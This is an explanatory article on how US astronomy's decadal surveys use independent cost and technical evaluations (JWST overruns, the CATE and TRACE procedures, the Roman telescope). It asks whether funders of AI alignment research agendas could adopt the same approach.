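# Independent assessment of the cost and tractability of AI alignment research agendas

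## What is an independent cost and tractability assessment, and why did astronomy adopt one?

An independent cost and tractability assessment is an outside estimate of what a research programme would cost and how tractable its problem is, meaning how much progress a funder can expect from a stated amount of money and time. Since 2010, US astronomers have relied on outside estimates of cost and technical risk for the large telescopes and spacecraft that compete for public money. AI alignment research is a candidate for the same treatment because its funders also choose among expensive and uncertain programmes.

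An alignment agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, with its own methods and claims about how it would help. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what a trained model is computing from the numbers inside it. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways for people to use AI systems to check work that is too long or difficult to check alone. Some mathematicians study goal-directed agents in the abstract. They mostly need salaries, while an interpretability group also needs computing power, sometimes a lot of it.

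Cost, tractability and effect on safety are separate questions. A group can finish everything it proposed, on time and within budget, without making AI systems any safer. Evidence on whether an agenda would improve safety therefore has to come from something other than a cost estimate, possibly from experts' ratings of agendas.

### Decadal surveys and the price of a telescope

A decadal survey is a report in which a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, ranks a scientific field's priorities for the next ten years. Astronomers produced the first in 1964, for telescopes on the ground. By 2015, when the National Academies published *The Space Science Decadal Surveys*, there had been eleven, and planetary science, Earth science and solar physics had adopted the practice. Volunteers from the field spend about two years on each survey. Officials at NASA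 and the National Science Foundation, which fund most of the resulting projects, describe the surveys with words like "blueprint".

A committee ranks projects by weighing what it would like to know against what the available money can achieve, so a project's price directly affects its rank. One participant in a 2012 workshop called the surveys a "sword and shield" because a high rank helps a project win approval and later helps it survive attempts at cancellation. If the committee relies on a cost estimate that is far too low, it misinforms Congress and may also give years of protection to a project that it would have ranked lower, or asked for in a smaller version, at the true cost.

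The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), the infrared successor to the Hubble telescope, became the standard example. The 2001 survey committee ranked it first among large space projects and estimated its cost at $1 billion. Most of the later figures below come from a timeline that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology published in *The Next Great Observatory* (2011).

| Date and occasion | Estimated total cost | Planned launch |
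|---|---|---|
| June 1997, early feasibility report | $0.5 billion | 2007 |
| 2001, decadal survey | $1 billion | 2007 or 2008 |
| Summer 2002, start of detailed definition | $2.5 billion | 2010 |
| March 2005, NASA's revision | $4.5 billion | 2013 |
| July 2008, NASA's formal commitment | $5 billion | June 2014 |
| October 2010, review panel | $6.5 billion | September 2015 |
| September 2011, replan | $8.8 billion | October 2018 |

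The revision of March 2005 added a billion dollars to NASA's figure, which had already reached $3.5 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explained the increase in *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope* (2006). About half came from delay: NASA lost a year because it decided late to launch on a European rocket, and ten more months because the budgets for 2006 and 2007 were too small. Changes, mainly to the requirements, accounted for over a third, and a larger reserve made up the rest. In April 2006 a review team told NASA that a project this complex should hold back 25 to 30 percent for unforeseen problems. Even after this increase in the reserve, JWST had about 19 percent, and almost none of it was available before 2011.

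In July 2008 NASA held the review at which it formally committed to a budget for the James Webb Space Telescope. Its managers believed afterwards that they had a 70 percent chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion. Two years later Senator Barbara Mikulski, whose subcommittee oversaw NASA's funding, asked for an outside review. The panel, led by John Casani of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concluded that the project had never had any chance of meeting that plan. NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010) attributes the failure to budgeting and management rather than to the engineering, which was good and often excellent.

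Few of the problems the panel found in the 2008 budget are specific to telescopes. The project team had not made a new estimate of the cost of the remaining work, and it had left out extra work that it already knew about. In the panel's reading, the team had simply copied the president's budget request from earlier that year, which showed what the government had planned to spend. The budget had annual costs falling by 58 percent by 2011, although the costs of such projects normally keep rising after the preliminary design. When money ran short, managers postponed work to later years, when it typically cost two or three times as much because other tasks had been waiting on it.

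NASA's own Independent Program Assessment Office, which was separate from the project but not from the agency, had prepared a better estimate for the 2008 review. It was $0.5 billion higher than the budget NASA approved, but the review board was free to ignore it. Using it probably would not have saved the project by itself, since about $5.5 billion is still well below the panel's $6.5 billion and even further below the replan's $8.8 billion. But the comparison is a little unfair to the office, because some of the later cost came from starting with too little money and deferring work.

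The size of the overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) gives the replanned cost as $8.835 billion, which is 78 percent above the baseline NASA had formally adopted and almost nine times the 1999 projection. In the National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017), a later committee objected to comparisons with early projections. It argued that early figures are often not proper estimates or come from a mission's advocates, and that only the independent estimates made at NASA's formal commitment are valid. This seems a fair rule for judging NASA's managers, but it does not help a survey committee, which has to rank missions years before that commitment using only the early figures.

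### What the overrun did to everyone else

NASA's science budget is roughly fixed from year to year, so the extra money for JWST came at the expense of other projects. The JWST replan needed about $1.2 billion more over fiscal years 2012 to 2016 than the president had requested. NASA proposed to take half of it from its other science programmes, except Earth science, and half from the account that covers agency-wide support. It also moved JWST out of the astrophysics budget and ran it as a separate programme.

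The next survey's committee, which reported in 2010, had already made its plans with NASA's assurances that JWST was on track. It assumed a launch by the middle of the decade and chose as its top large space mission the Wide-Field Infrared Survey Telescope, a project to study dark energy and planets around other stars. By December 2011, the House committee's staff expected that work on the new telescope could not start until JWST had flown. SpaceNews had reported similar fears after the review panel's findings came out in November 2010. Experts thought JWST's cost growth would endanger funding for observatories already in orbit, and might wipe out large new ones along with many cheaper projects.

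JWST came close to cancellation in July 2011, when a House appropriations subcommittee voted to give it no money for the following year. The subcommittee reasoned that NASA would keep exceeding its budgets until overruns had consequences. The Senate disagreed, and Congress funded the telescope that November. It launched in December 2021.

### The 2008 law and the 2007 precedent

The U.S. Congress called for independent estimates before the estimated cost of JWST rose to $8.8 billion, so that increase cannot have been the reason. In the NASA Authorization Act of 15 October 2008, *110th Congress Public Law 422*, Congress told NASA that its agreements with the National Academies for decadal surveys must include "independent estimates of the life cycle costs and technical readiness of missions" that the surveys assess, "whenever possible". Life-cycle cost is the total cost of a mission from development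 through launch to the end of operations. Technical readiness is how far the necessary technology has been developed. The same wording is now in the U.S. Code, under *National Academies decadal surveys* (2010). NASA had committed itself to JWST at about $5 billion three months before the act passed, and still thought the figure sound. The panel's report came two years after the act, and the replan nearly three years after it.

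Congress did know that JWST's cost had grown from $1 billion to several times that. It also knew that other missions had the same problem, and in the same act it ordered an outside study of why NASA's science missions cost more than planned. The National Research Council, the arm of the Academies that ran such studies, published the results in *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010). The report found that earlier analyses put average growth anywhere from 23 to 77 percent, partly because they covered different missions and partly because they measured growth from different starting points. For the Chandra X-ray telescope, one analysis gave growth of 5 percent, another minus 2 percent, and a third, which counted from the mission's first appearance in the budget, 194 percent.

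Cost growth was also very uneven. In the largest set, of 40 NASA missions, 11 accounted for 80 percent of the extra cost, and about half stayed within 15 percent of their budgets. Applying a standard mark-up to every proposal would therefore give the wrong cost for most of them. To be worth paying for, an assessor has to identify in advance the quarter or so of missions that will cause most of the growth, which is harder than applying a mark-up.

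The 2008 mandate followed two other reforms. In December 2005 Congress required NASA to report any project on course to run 15 percent over its development budget or six months behind schedule. In March 2006 NASA's administrator ordered that projects be funded at their 70th-percentile estimate, the budget judged to have a 70 percent chance of being enough. Both measures apply to projects that NASA has already taken up, whereas the 2008 law applied to the earlier stage when scientists decide what to request.

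According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned in Decadal Planning in Space Science* (2013), the Academies' space board first used independent cost estimates in 2007, when a Council committee compared five proposed mission areas in NASA's Beyond Einstein programme. The programme concerned black holes, dark energy and the early universe. The committee's task included judging whether the teams' technology plans, management plans and cost estimates were realistic (NASA, 2008). Its report, *NASA's Beyond Einstein Program* (2007), has a full chapter on readiness and cost.

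The committee for the Earth science survey of the same year estimated mission costs without outside help. Nobody had asked it to estimate costs and it had no money for the work, but it devised its own method and priced some 30 mission concepts between January and May 2006. Randall Friedl, who described the exercise at the 2012 workshop, called it "prehistoric" and thought the results good to one significant figure at best. They were still enough to show that NASA's expected budget would not cover the smallest programme the scientists considered credible, and the proponents merged their 30 concepts into 17. But the estimates were too rough to price individual missions safely, and Friedl said the lack of realistic costs for key concepts caused a lot of trouble afterwards.

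### Who counts as independent

The astronomy survey of 2010 was the first decadal survey to work under the law. Under its instructions, the committee had to review the readiness of the technology, assess the risks, and develop its own cost figures with help from an outside contractor. The instructions also specified that the committee "will not uncritically accept estimates provided by activity proponents or the agencies". The resulting procedure was called cost and technical evaluation, or CATE. Later surveys have used a version of it, more recently under the name TRACE.

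"Independent" here means that neither the people proposing the work nor the body paying for it produces the estimate. Proponents want their project chosen, and a low price helps. Funders can also be tempted to accept a low estimate. NASA had good reason to want JWST to succeed, but its astrophysics division had a fixed budget and other missions to keep going, and in 2008 it accepted a figure that fitted the budget. A funder may still pay for an independent estimate, as NASA does when it sponsors the decadal surveys.

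A foundation choosing among alignment agendas is in roughly the same position as the survey committee of 2001. Its estimates of costs and prospects come mostly from the researchers who want to do the work. Their cost estimates can be too low even when they are careful and honest. They know the agenda best, but the plan they know best is usually the one in which the experiments succeed, and a smaller request is easier to grant. When an AI company pays its own staff to do alignment research, the proponent and funder are the same organisation, so by astronomy's definition nobody inside the company could supply the independent estimate. An internal office like NASA's might still catch part of the error if someone had to act on its estimate.

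The words "whenever possible" allow an exception for missions that are still too vague to price, which may matter more for alignment than it did for astronomy. A telescope team can usually give the estimator a design that specifies the mirror size and the instruments, but an alignment researcher may have only a question and a method for studying it.

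## How does astronomy's independent evaluation work, step by step?

Astronomers propose space missions while the design exists only on paper, and most designs change a good deal before launch. A CATE forecasts what a mission will have cost by launch, so it includes money for changes not yet planned. This makes it more pessimistic than an ordinary independent cost estimate, which is usually made once a project has matured and covers the design as it then stands. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space systems, won the contract for the 2010 astronomy survey and has done the evaluations for later surveys too.

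### Choosing the candidates

*New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (National Research Council, 2010) describes the first use of the procedure. The survey committee first asked astronomers for short notices of intent, to gauge roughly what it would have to assess. It then collected white papers and sent the project teams two rounds of requests for information. Battel, a member of the committee, lists what teams had to supply in the second round in the slides *NRC Decadal Survey Implementation Cost And Technical Evaluation (CATE)*. The list included the science goals, the performance the mission needed to reach them, up to three technologies that still needed development, the partners, the schedule, and any cost estimates the team already had, with the date of each and the organisation that made it.

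Panels of scientists then picked the candidates for evaluation, based mainly on scientific priority but also on whether the technical approach made sense, and the committee approved the choice. Only large projects qualified, those costing more than about $350 million for NASA and $75 million for the other two agencies. Aerospace evaluated 17 of them.

Planetary scientists, whose survey came out a year later, put more work into the designs beforehand. According to the National Research Council's *Vision and Voyages for Planetary Science in the Decade 2013-2022* (2011), their panels identified 26 missions, and the committee commissioned engineering studies of the more promising ones at NASA centres and similar laboratories. A scientist from the panels joined each study team to make sure the engineers kept to the original scientific aims. The committee sent the best 13 to Aerospace.

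### The technical review

Aerospace's engineers look for the few problems most likely to keep a mission from doing what its team promises. They check whether the key technologies are as far along as the team claims, and whether the spacecraft has enough spare power and is light enough for its rocket. They then rate the mission's risk. The early surveys used low, medium and high, and Aerospace later added two levels in between. In the 2023 planetary survey, for example, a large mission to Venus was rated "medium-high", which means significant new development, thin or negative margins, or a significant risk of missing major objectives.

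The engineers also pass their findings to the cost and schedule estimators. If the engineers think an instrument will end up heavier than the team expects, the estimators price the heavier instrument. This converts a technical concern into an amount of money, which a committee can compare across very different missions.

### Pricing the design as drawn

A project team usually estimates from the bottom up, by listing the parts and tasks and adding up their costs. Aerospace starts from hardware that somebody has already built and paid for, and adjusts its actual cost to allow for the differences. The adjustment uses a formula, fitted to past projects, that predicts cost from properties such as mass, power and data rate:

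estimate for new item = actual cost of old item × (formula's cost for new item ÷ formula's cost for old item)

Suppose a finished camera cost $60 million, and the formula gives $50 million for that camera and $75 million for the proposed one. The estimate is then 60 × 75 ÷ 50, or $90 million. The old camera cost 20 percent more than the formula predicts, and the estimators assume the new one will too. Because the extra cost may have had a cause specific to the old camera, they repeat the calculation with several other past instruments. They also run general cost models, including one that NASA built from data on hundreds of scientific instruments.

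Management and systems engineering costs can't easily be estimated by comparison with past hardware, so Aerospace adds them as a percentage of the hardware cost. On the past missions it uses, that percentage averaged 18% and ranged from 11% to 28%. Aerospace takes a few small costs, such as that of the initial study phase, from the project team.

The estimates from the analogies and models always differ somewhat, and the estimators use the differences to measure uncertainty. For each part of the mission, they take the average estimate as the most likely cost, the lowest as the minimum, and the highest plus 8 to 57 percent as the maximum. They add 8 percent for existing hardware handled by a very experienced team, and 57 percent for something nobody has built before, handled by a team new to the work.

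A computer then picks a random cost for each part, choosing values near the most likely one more often, and adds them up. After many repetitions, the totals form an S-curve, a graph of the probability that each possible budget will be enough. The survey committees asked for the 70th-percentile estimate, the same level NASA used for its own projects. The difference between this estimate and the sum of the most likely costs is the reserve the project should hold for overruns.

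### Why the estimators add threats

All of this assumes the team will build the mission as designed, at the weight and on the schedule it has planned. Past teams rarely did. The National Academies' 2015 review of the surveys cites data on 20 space missions. Between the start of preliminary design and launch, their mass grew by an average of 37 percent, power needs by 41 percent, cost by 56 percent and development time by 38 percent.

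Aerospace therefore adds amounts called threats, for problems that have not happened yet but often do. The Aerospace Corporation's *CATE Overview* (2016) describes three kinds:

- **Design growth.** The estimators repeat the whole cost calculation with a heavier and more power-hungry spacecraft. For instruments, they allow 60 percent extra mass in the earliest designs, falling to 30 percent in more advanced ones.
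- **Delay.** They build a second S-curve from the time that past missions took, and compare its 70th percentile with the team's schedule. They multiply the extra months by the project's monthly spending, since the team will already have hired its staff and will have to keep paying them.
- **A larger rocket.** If the heavier spacecraft leaves less than 10 percent of the rocket's capacity spare, they add the cost of moving to the next size up.

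Battel gives the full evaluation of the Joint Dark Energy Mission (JDEM), a proposed space telescope for studying why the universe's expansion is speeding up. The figures below are rounded and in millions of 2009 dollars.

| Item | Project's estimate | Aerospace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial study phase | 44 | 44 |
| Management and systems engineering | 45 | 98 |
| Instruments | 251 | 308 |
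| Spacecraft | 174 | 243 |
| Ground systems | 98 | 92 |
| Operations, data analysis and outreach | 160 | 183 |
| Reserves | 172 | 309 |
| Launch | 161 | 154 |
| **Total without threats** | **1,105** | **1,432** |
| Threat: nine months' delay | – | 82 |
| Threat: 389 kg and 135 watts extra | – | 102 |
| **Total with threats** | **1,105** | **1,617** |

Aerospace's total is 46 percent above the project's. Threats account for a little over a third of the difference, while larger reserves and more expensive hardware account for about a quarter each. Without the threats, Aerospace's total would still be 30 percent above the project's.

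According to Aerospace, project teams object to the design-growth threat more than to anything else. A team is usually defending a particular design and sees no reason to pay for changes it does not intend to make. But the comparison with past missions would be unfair without some allowance for growth, because Aerospace knows the final weight and cost of those missions, whereas a new design will probably keep getting heavier. Leaving the threat out would most benefit the least developed proposals, because their teams have had the least time to discover what is missing.

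The threat for delay seems harder to defend. The final costs of past missions already include the cost of their own delays, so adding more for delay may count some of the same money twice. The size of a threat also depends on the allowance the estimators choose. In its 2016 slides, Aerospace used what looks like the same example with 288 kg of extra mass instead of 389, and the total was $27 million lower.

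These allowances make up a large part of the final price. The National Research Council reported that, for the space missions in the 2010 survey, reserves averaged 19 percent of the evaluated cost and threats 18 percent. Together they exceeded the combined share of the instruments, at 20 percent, and the spacecraft, at 12 percent.

### What the 2010 results meant

The committee published detailed results for three large missions. JDEM-Omega was a version of the dark energy telescope and resembled the one the committee later ranked first. LISA was a set of spacecraft for detecting gravitational waves, and IXO was an X-ray observatory. Aerospace's totals for the three averaged 55 percent above NASA's project estimates.

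NASA's figures fell at about the 10 to 15 percent point of Aerospace's S-curves. If the curves were right, a mission budgeted at NASA's figure had at best about a one in seven chance of staying within budget. Judging by past projects, the committee expected NASA's estimates to rise to the 30 to 50 percent point by the end of detailed planning, unless the teams simplified their missions. Even then, the budgets would have had at most an even chance of being enough.

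The percentages are only as accurate as the model that produced them. If Aerospace had made its threats too large, every S-curve would have shifted towards higher costs, and NASA's estimates would have looked worse than they were. Only the missions' final costs could show whether this happened.

As a further check at the time, Aerospace plotted the three missions on a graph of cost against complexity, with about 40 successful missions of a similar kind. To make the comparison fair, it left out launch, operations and some other costs. Aerospace's estimates were above the average line for missions of the same complexity, as 70th-percentile estimates should be. NASA's were near or below the line, and the committee concluded that Aerospace's figures were reasonable.

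This support is weaker than it may seem. Aerospace developed the tool used for the check and also produced the estimates, and it probably drew on many of the same past missions for both. JWST set the complex end of the scale, but it was years from launch and its cost was still rising. An estimate near the average for finished missions should also have roughly an even chance of being enough, which is much more favorable to NASA than 10 to 15 percent. The committee considered the two results consistent, but the results agree more closely on the direction of NASA's error than on its size.

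### The Jupiter Europa Orbiter

The planetary survey of 2011 shows how an evaluation can change a decision. Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, probably has an ocean under its ice, and the previous survey had ranked a spacecraft to study it as the top large mission. By 2010 NASA had a well-developed plan for one, the Jupiter Europa Orbiter. NASA's *Jupiter Europa Orbiter Component of EJSM* (2010) estimated its cost at $3.8 billion, including expected inflation. Aerospace's estimate was $4.7 billion in 2015 dollars.

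The real gap was probably wider than $0.9 billion, because the two figures treat inflation differently. The team's study also gives a total of about $3.5 billion, apparently for the same plan in 2015 dollars, and $3.9 billion with the larger reserves that the survey required (50 percent on development and 25 percent on operations). If both totals are in 2015 dollars, Aerospace's estimate was roughly 35 percent above the first and 20 percent above the second.

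The committee used only Aerospace's figures in its recommendations. It ranked the orbiter second among large missions and thought the scientific case for it compelling. But according to the National Research Council, spending $4.7 billion of NASA's expected budget on it would have eliminated too many other missions. The committee recommended flying the orbiter only if NASA both scaled it down and obtained a bigger planetary budget. It also drew up a second programme, without the orbiter, in case the extra money did not come. That programme kept a mission to Uranus, which ranked third, because NASA could afford its $2.7 billion cost.

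The top-ranked mission was MAX-C, a Mars rover that would collect rock samples for a later return to Earth. Aerospace estimated that it would cost $3.5 billion. The committee set a limit of $2.5 billion and told NASA to postpone or cancel the rover if a new independent evaluation could not confirm that it would stay within that limit.

The Europa mission changed partly for reasons other than the estimate. SpaceNews reported that NASA abandoned the $4.7 billion version in 2011 after the White House announced plans to shrink the planetary programme. The orbiter would have been expensive even at the team's own price, so the committee might have asked for a smaller one anyway. NASA's Jim Green told Spaceflight Now that the mission was too expensive and that scientists had directed the agency to find a cheaper option. One later option was Clipper, a spacecraft that would fly past Europa 32 times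 instead of orbiting it. Its planners expected it to cost $1.98 billion to $2.2 billion, excluding the launch.

### Who answers for the estimate

In the 2010 survey, Aerospace worked as a consultant to the National Research Council and was not part of the committee. It certified the final estimates as its own independent work. The committee had to review the estimates and decide whether to accept them, so it could reject one it found unconvincing, but it could not change the number and still present it as Aerospace's.

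In practice, the committee and the contractor worked closely together. Panel members explained the projects to the contractor so that it would not misread the details, and the committee commented on drafts. In the planetary survey, the committee asked Aerospace to look at cheaper versions of at least four missions. This contact need not affect the estimators' judgement, since it mostly concerns what they should be pricing. But in 2010 the committee also helped Aerospace work out the rules for calculating threats and then adapted those rules to particular missions, so it had some influence on cost estimates that were supposed to be independent.

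The project teams had much less contact with the estimators. In an ordinary independent cost estimate, the estimator and the team go through their differences and try to explain them. Aerospace does not do this during a survey, partly because the committees want to keep their deliberations confidential. It may send a team questions, but the team cannot dispute the result. This protects the estimate from pressure, but a misunderstanding may go uncorrected.

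Before the 2020 survey, the separation between Aerospace and the teams became less strict. *Aerospace Support to the Decadal Study Large Mission Concept Teams* (Emmons 2017) describes how NASA gave each team preparing a large mission 400 hours of Aerospace's advice on risks, technology plans and design choices. The advice ran from March 2017 to the end of 2018 and excluded the full cost evaluation. Emmons, who worked for Aerospace, wrote that the company meant to avoid a conflict of interest with the National Academies. Separating the advice from the evaluation helps with that. But Aerospace later evaluated versions of the same missions for the survey, and it is harder to call a design risky after spending nearly two years helping to improve it.

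### What had changed by 2020

By the 2020 astronomy survey, the procedure had been renamed technical risk and cost evaluation, or TRACE. *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), the National Academies' report of the next planetary survey, attributes the change to the 2015 review, which found that the evaluations worked best as a check on whether a recommendation was reasonable, and that the missions NASA eventually built could differ a lot from the designs Aerospace had priced. The Academies therefore wanted the evaluations to focus more on technical readiness and risk, and less on the cost figure.

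Most of the steps stayed the same, including the threats, the S-curves and the 70th percentile, but the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023) describes several practical changes. The panels sent a detailed questionnaire to well-developed projects and a shorter one to those at an earlier stage, instead of sending everyone the same questions. Liaisons carried information between Aerospace, the panels and the main committee. Aerospace presented its results directly to the panels, early enough for the committee to use them in its decisions. The survey brought in other specialists where Aerospace lacked expertise, which mattered most for ground telescopes.

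NASA also had a separate team review its large missions, so the panels could compare the project's, NASA's and Aerospace's assessments of each one. The Academies also claimed less for the results, describing them as broad guidance on technical risks and likely ranges of cost and schedule, "but not definitive cost or schedule estimates".

A rough cost range is still very useful to a committee, especially one that also knows what a smaller mission would cost. For the Venus mission rated "medium-high", Aerospace estimated that removing the balloon and two small satellites would lower the cost to about $5.7 billion. Removing the lander and the satellites but keeping the balloon would lower it to about $3.8 billion.

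Aerospace needs a specific design even to produce such rough figures. The 2023 planetary survey considered 33 mission concepts and sent 17 to Aerospace, after engineers had worked out each of those in enough detail. For three of the 17, the documents still lacked necessary information, and the survey had to ask the original teams for more before Aerospace could finish.

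## Were the astronomy estimates right, and do they work where there is little history to go on?

The best test of an early estimate is the mission's final cost, but that may not be known for a long time. The 2010 survey's top-ranked large space mission launched on 30 August 2026 as the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope. CBS News' *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," launches into space* (2026) puts its cost at $4.3 billion. In 2010, Aerospace estimated that JDEM-Omega, the design Roman grew out of, would cost $1.6 billion.

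### From JDEM-Omega to the Roman telescope

NASA never built JDEM-Omega. According to The Aerospace Corporation's *WFIRST and AFTA CATE Results* (2014), the survey committee used it as a representative design, then changed some scientific goals and renamed the mission WFIRST. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, later gave NASA a telescope with a 2.4-metre mirror, nearly twice as wide as the one in NASA's plans. NASA also added a coronagraph, an instrument that blocks a star's light so astronomers can see planets around it.

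| Who made the estimate, and when | Design | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, 2010 | JDEM-Omega | $1.6 billion |
| Aerospace, 2011 | 1.3-metre mirror | $1.8 billion |
| Aerospace, 2013 | Donated 2.4-metre telescope, no coronagraph | $2.1 billion |
| Project managers, at the start of formal planning | 2.4-metre telescope with coronagraph | $3.2 billion |
| Independent review, 2017 | The same mission, further developed | $3.93 billion |
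| NASA, before the pandemic | After cuts ordered in 2017 | $3.9 billion |
| NASA, 2021 | The same, with pandemic delays | $4.3 billion |

The project managers' figure comes from SpacePolicyOnline's *With Downsizing of WFIRST, CAA Asks if Coronagraph is Really Needed*, the 2017 figure from ExecutiveGov, and the last two from NASA Watch's *GAO Report on Roman Space Telescope*. The later totals probably include expected inflation and Aerospace's do not, so the table exaggerates the growth. But inflation explains only a small part of that growth. SpacePolicyOnline's *Zurbuchen Directs Goddard To Downscope WFIRST* puts the 2010 estimate at $1.8 billion after adjusting for inflation.

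Much of the increase came from changes to the mission. The 2017 review blamed NASA headquarters' decisions to use the 2.4-metre telescope, add the coronagraph and adopt a mixed approach to contracting. The pandemic then added about $0.4 billion. Aerospace could not have foreseen any of this in 2010.

The 2013 design, which used the free telescope, had a total estimate $342 million higher than the 2011 design's. It cut Aerospace's estimate for the telescope from $201 million to $120 million, but the observatory's mass without fuel rose from 2,336 kg to 4,520 kg, and it needed a bigger spacecraft. Before launch costs and threats, the two designs were within $2 million of each other, at about $1.43 billion. Launch costs and threats made up nearly all of the difference in the totals, including $186 million in case the observatory became too heavy for its rocket.

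The larger telescope can't explain the growth after 2013, however, because Aerospace's $2.1 billion estimate already included it. The coronagraph and inflation must account for some of the next $1.8 billion of growth. It is hard to tell how much of the rest came from further changes and how much from an estimate that was too low.

A changed design also only partly excuses a CATE's error, because a CATE is supposed to predict what a mission will cost after the usual changes. In 2010 Aerospace allowed for 389 kg of extra mass. The 2013 design was more than two tonnes heavier than the 2011 one, which no allowance for ordinary growth would have covered. The evaluation was right to raise the project's own estimate of $1.1 billion, but it raised it by far too little for the telescope that NASA eventually built.

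The 2017 review came much closer, at $3.93 billion, though this may be partly luck. NASA ordered the project to cut the mission back to $3.2 billion as soon as it had the review, so the design the reviewers priced might have cost more than the one that flew.

### Cost growth before and after 2006

Roman was a success by NASA's usual measure. GAO's *NASA* (2026) found that its cost was within the $4.316 billion budget set in 2021, and NASA said in April 2026 that Roman would launch under cost and eight months early. Jamie Dunn, the project manager, credited steady funding from NASA and Congress and a design made to fit a cost cap, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Roman Space Telescope Launching in September*. The 2021 budget was about 10 percent higher than NASA's pre-pandemic figure and, without adjusting for inflation, about 170 percent higher than Aerospace's 2010 estimate.

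The best-known evidence that NASA has improved measures cost growth from the later starting points. Robert Bitten of Aerospace compared 42 missions from three periods: up to 1999, from 2000 to 2005, and after NASA's 2006 rule that it should budget projects at their 70th-percentile estimate. He measured growth from two reviews, one just before preliminary design and one just after it, when NASA commits to a budget. Bitten told the 2017 National Academies committee that the new rule was making a difference. By GAO's figures, average growth in development cost had also fallen, to about 1.3 percent by 2016, excluding JWST.

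This is weak evidence for the evaluations in decadal surveys. Bitten's measurements start years after a survey has ranked a mission, so they miss the kind of cost growth that took WFIRST from $1.6 billion to $3.9 billion. Also, the first survey to use a CATE came out in 2010, four years into his last period, and many of the missions in that group cannot have had one.

The comparison has problems even as a test of the budgeting rule. A 70th-percentile budget is larger than one with an even chance of being enough, so a mission can show less cost growth without becoming any cheaper. A mission that ends up costing $600 million shows 20 percent growth against a $500 million budget and none against a $600 million budget. A realistic budget is still useful, because NASA doesn't have to take money from other missions halfway through.

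Other things changed at NASA at about the same time. Congress required reports on overruns, and managers began to monitor spending more closely, in some cases monthly. The projects also became technically easier. GAO counted an average of 4.9 critical technologies per project in 2009 and 2.3 in 2016. Nine projects were only then reaching assembly and testing, when large overruns usually appear.

Ten years later, a few projects still account for most of the cost overruns. In July 2026, GAO put the total overruns of the 18 major projects in development at nearly $4.7 billion, almost three-quarters of it from the Orion crew capsule.

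### Ground telescopes without a cost database

Space missions are easier to estimate because Aerospace has records of many earlier ones. For the 2010 survey, it also had to evaluate nine ground-based projects, according to Persinger (2019) in *TRACE*. Almost no usable data existed on the cost of earlier large ground telescopes. Groups of universities and government agencies build them with public and private money, and each group manages the work in its own way. These telescopes had also only recently become as expensive as space missions.

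Aerospace therefore started from each project's own list of costs, which it reviewed with the survey's committee and panels. It then identified how each new telescope differed from existing ones, and estimated the cost and schedule of the new features by extrapolating from existing observatories.

An estimator who starts from a team's figures may miss whatever the team has forgotten. Aerospace still found that schedules tended to be too short and reserves too small. But it had no independent way to estimate operating costs, so the committee estimated them from the projects' figures and its members' experience. Some projects had too little data for a proper cost estimate, so Aerospace assessed only their technical readiness and risks (National Research Council).

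The National Academies' 2015 review was positive about the results. In a footnote, the reviewers reported that Aerospace had roughly predicted the cost growth of two giant observatories, the Thirty Meter Telescope and the Giant Magellan Telescope, despite its lack of experience with such projects. This evidence is encouraging but weak. The footnote gives no figures, and neither telescope was finished in 2015, so the reviewers must have compared Aerospace's estimates with newer estimates, not final costs. They were also judging a procedure that the Academies had commissioned.

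Outside estimates can also be too low. For a National Academies study of ways to find near-Earth asteroids, a different contractor, SAIC, estimated that a copy of the planned Large Synoptic Survey Telescope would cost $140 million to $340 million to build, in 2009 dollars. The telescope's own team expected to spend $390 million in 2007 dollars. A copy might well be cheaper than the original, and the committee had no mandate to reconcile the figures. It decided that the assessments were mainly useful for showing how mature each option was and what it would require.

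By the 2020 survey, Aerospace had collected data on more past facilities. But its evaluations of ground-based projects still left out operating costs and the threat of interrupted funding, according to the National Academies' *Independent Technical, Risk, and Cost Evaluation*. The survey's panels had to fill these gaps.

Aerospace has also developed a simpler check for one-of-a-kind facilities. In *Methodology for Assessing Reasonableness of Large Scientific Facilities' Costs*, Woods and Rockwell (2023) break a facility down until they reach items that other projects also have, such as engineers' salaries. They work out a reasonable range for each item, using sources such as published university pay rates, and see where the project's figure falls. In their invented example, the project budgets about $188,000 a year per scientist, which is close to the middle of the range, and about $112,000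 per technician, which is low but acceptable.

Their method needs an existing estimate to check, and they recommend it for established projects, not new ones. It also works better for prices than for quantities. An assessor can look up what an engineer earns, but not how many engineers a new kind of instrument will need. Similarly, for an alignment agenda, salaries and the price of a GPU-hour (one hour's use of one AI chip) would be easier to estimate than the number of researchers and GPU-hours needed.

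### Bounding a cost instead of pricing it

The 2007 Earth science survey's rough estimates were enough to sort missions into broad cost groups. At one significant figure, $300 million could mean anything from about $250 million to $350 million. The estimates became less reliable when proponents merged their missions, because the committee didn't know what scientific compromises each merger involved.

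Some of the missions cost much more than the survey had estimated. The survey suggested measuring soil moisture by reviving a cancelled mission, at an estimated $325 million. NASA launched a different version, called SMAP, in 2015, at a total cost of $915 million. For ICESat-2, which measures ice sheets, the survey committee wanted a near copy of an earlier satellite for $300 million. By 2018 NASA expected to spend more than twice that on a much more ambitious mission.

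Berrien Moore, who co-chaired the survey, told SpaceNews (2018) he was disappointed that NASA had not kept to the simpler plans. When the survey came out, NASA's leaders, including administrator Mike Griffin, had said its estimates were too low. Both explanations could be right, and as with Roman, the final costs don't show how much each one accounts for.

At the National Research Council's 2012 workshop, Randall Friedl distinguished between pricing a mission, which means estimating the cost of one particular design, and bounding its cost. Bounding means finding a range or an upper limit for the cost of reaching a scientific goal while leaving the design open. He recommended pricing for large, mature missions, especially those that earlier surveys had ranked, and preferred bounding for new ideas and for large collections of small and medium missions. The choice depended mainly on how settled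 the scientific requirements were.

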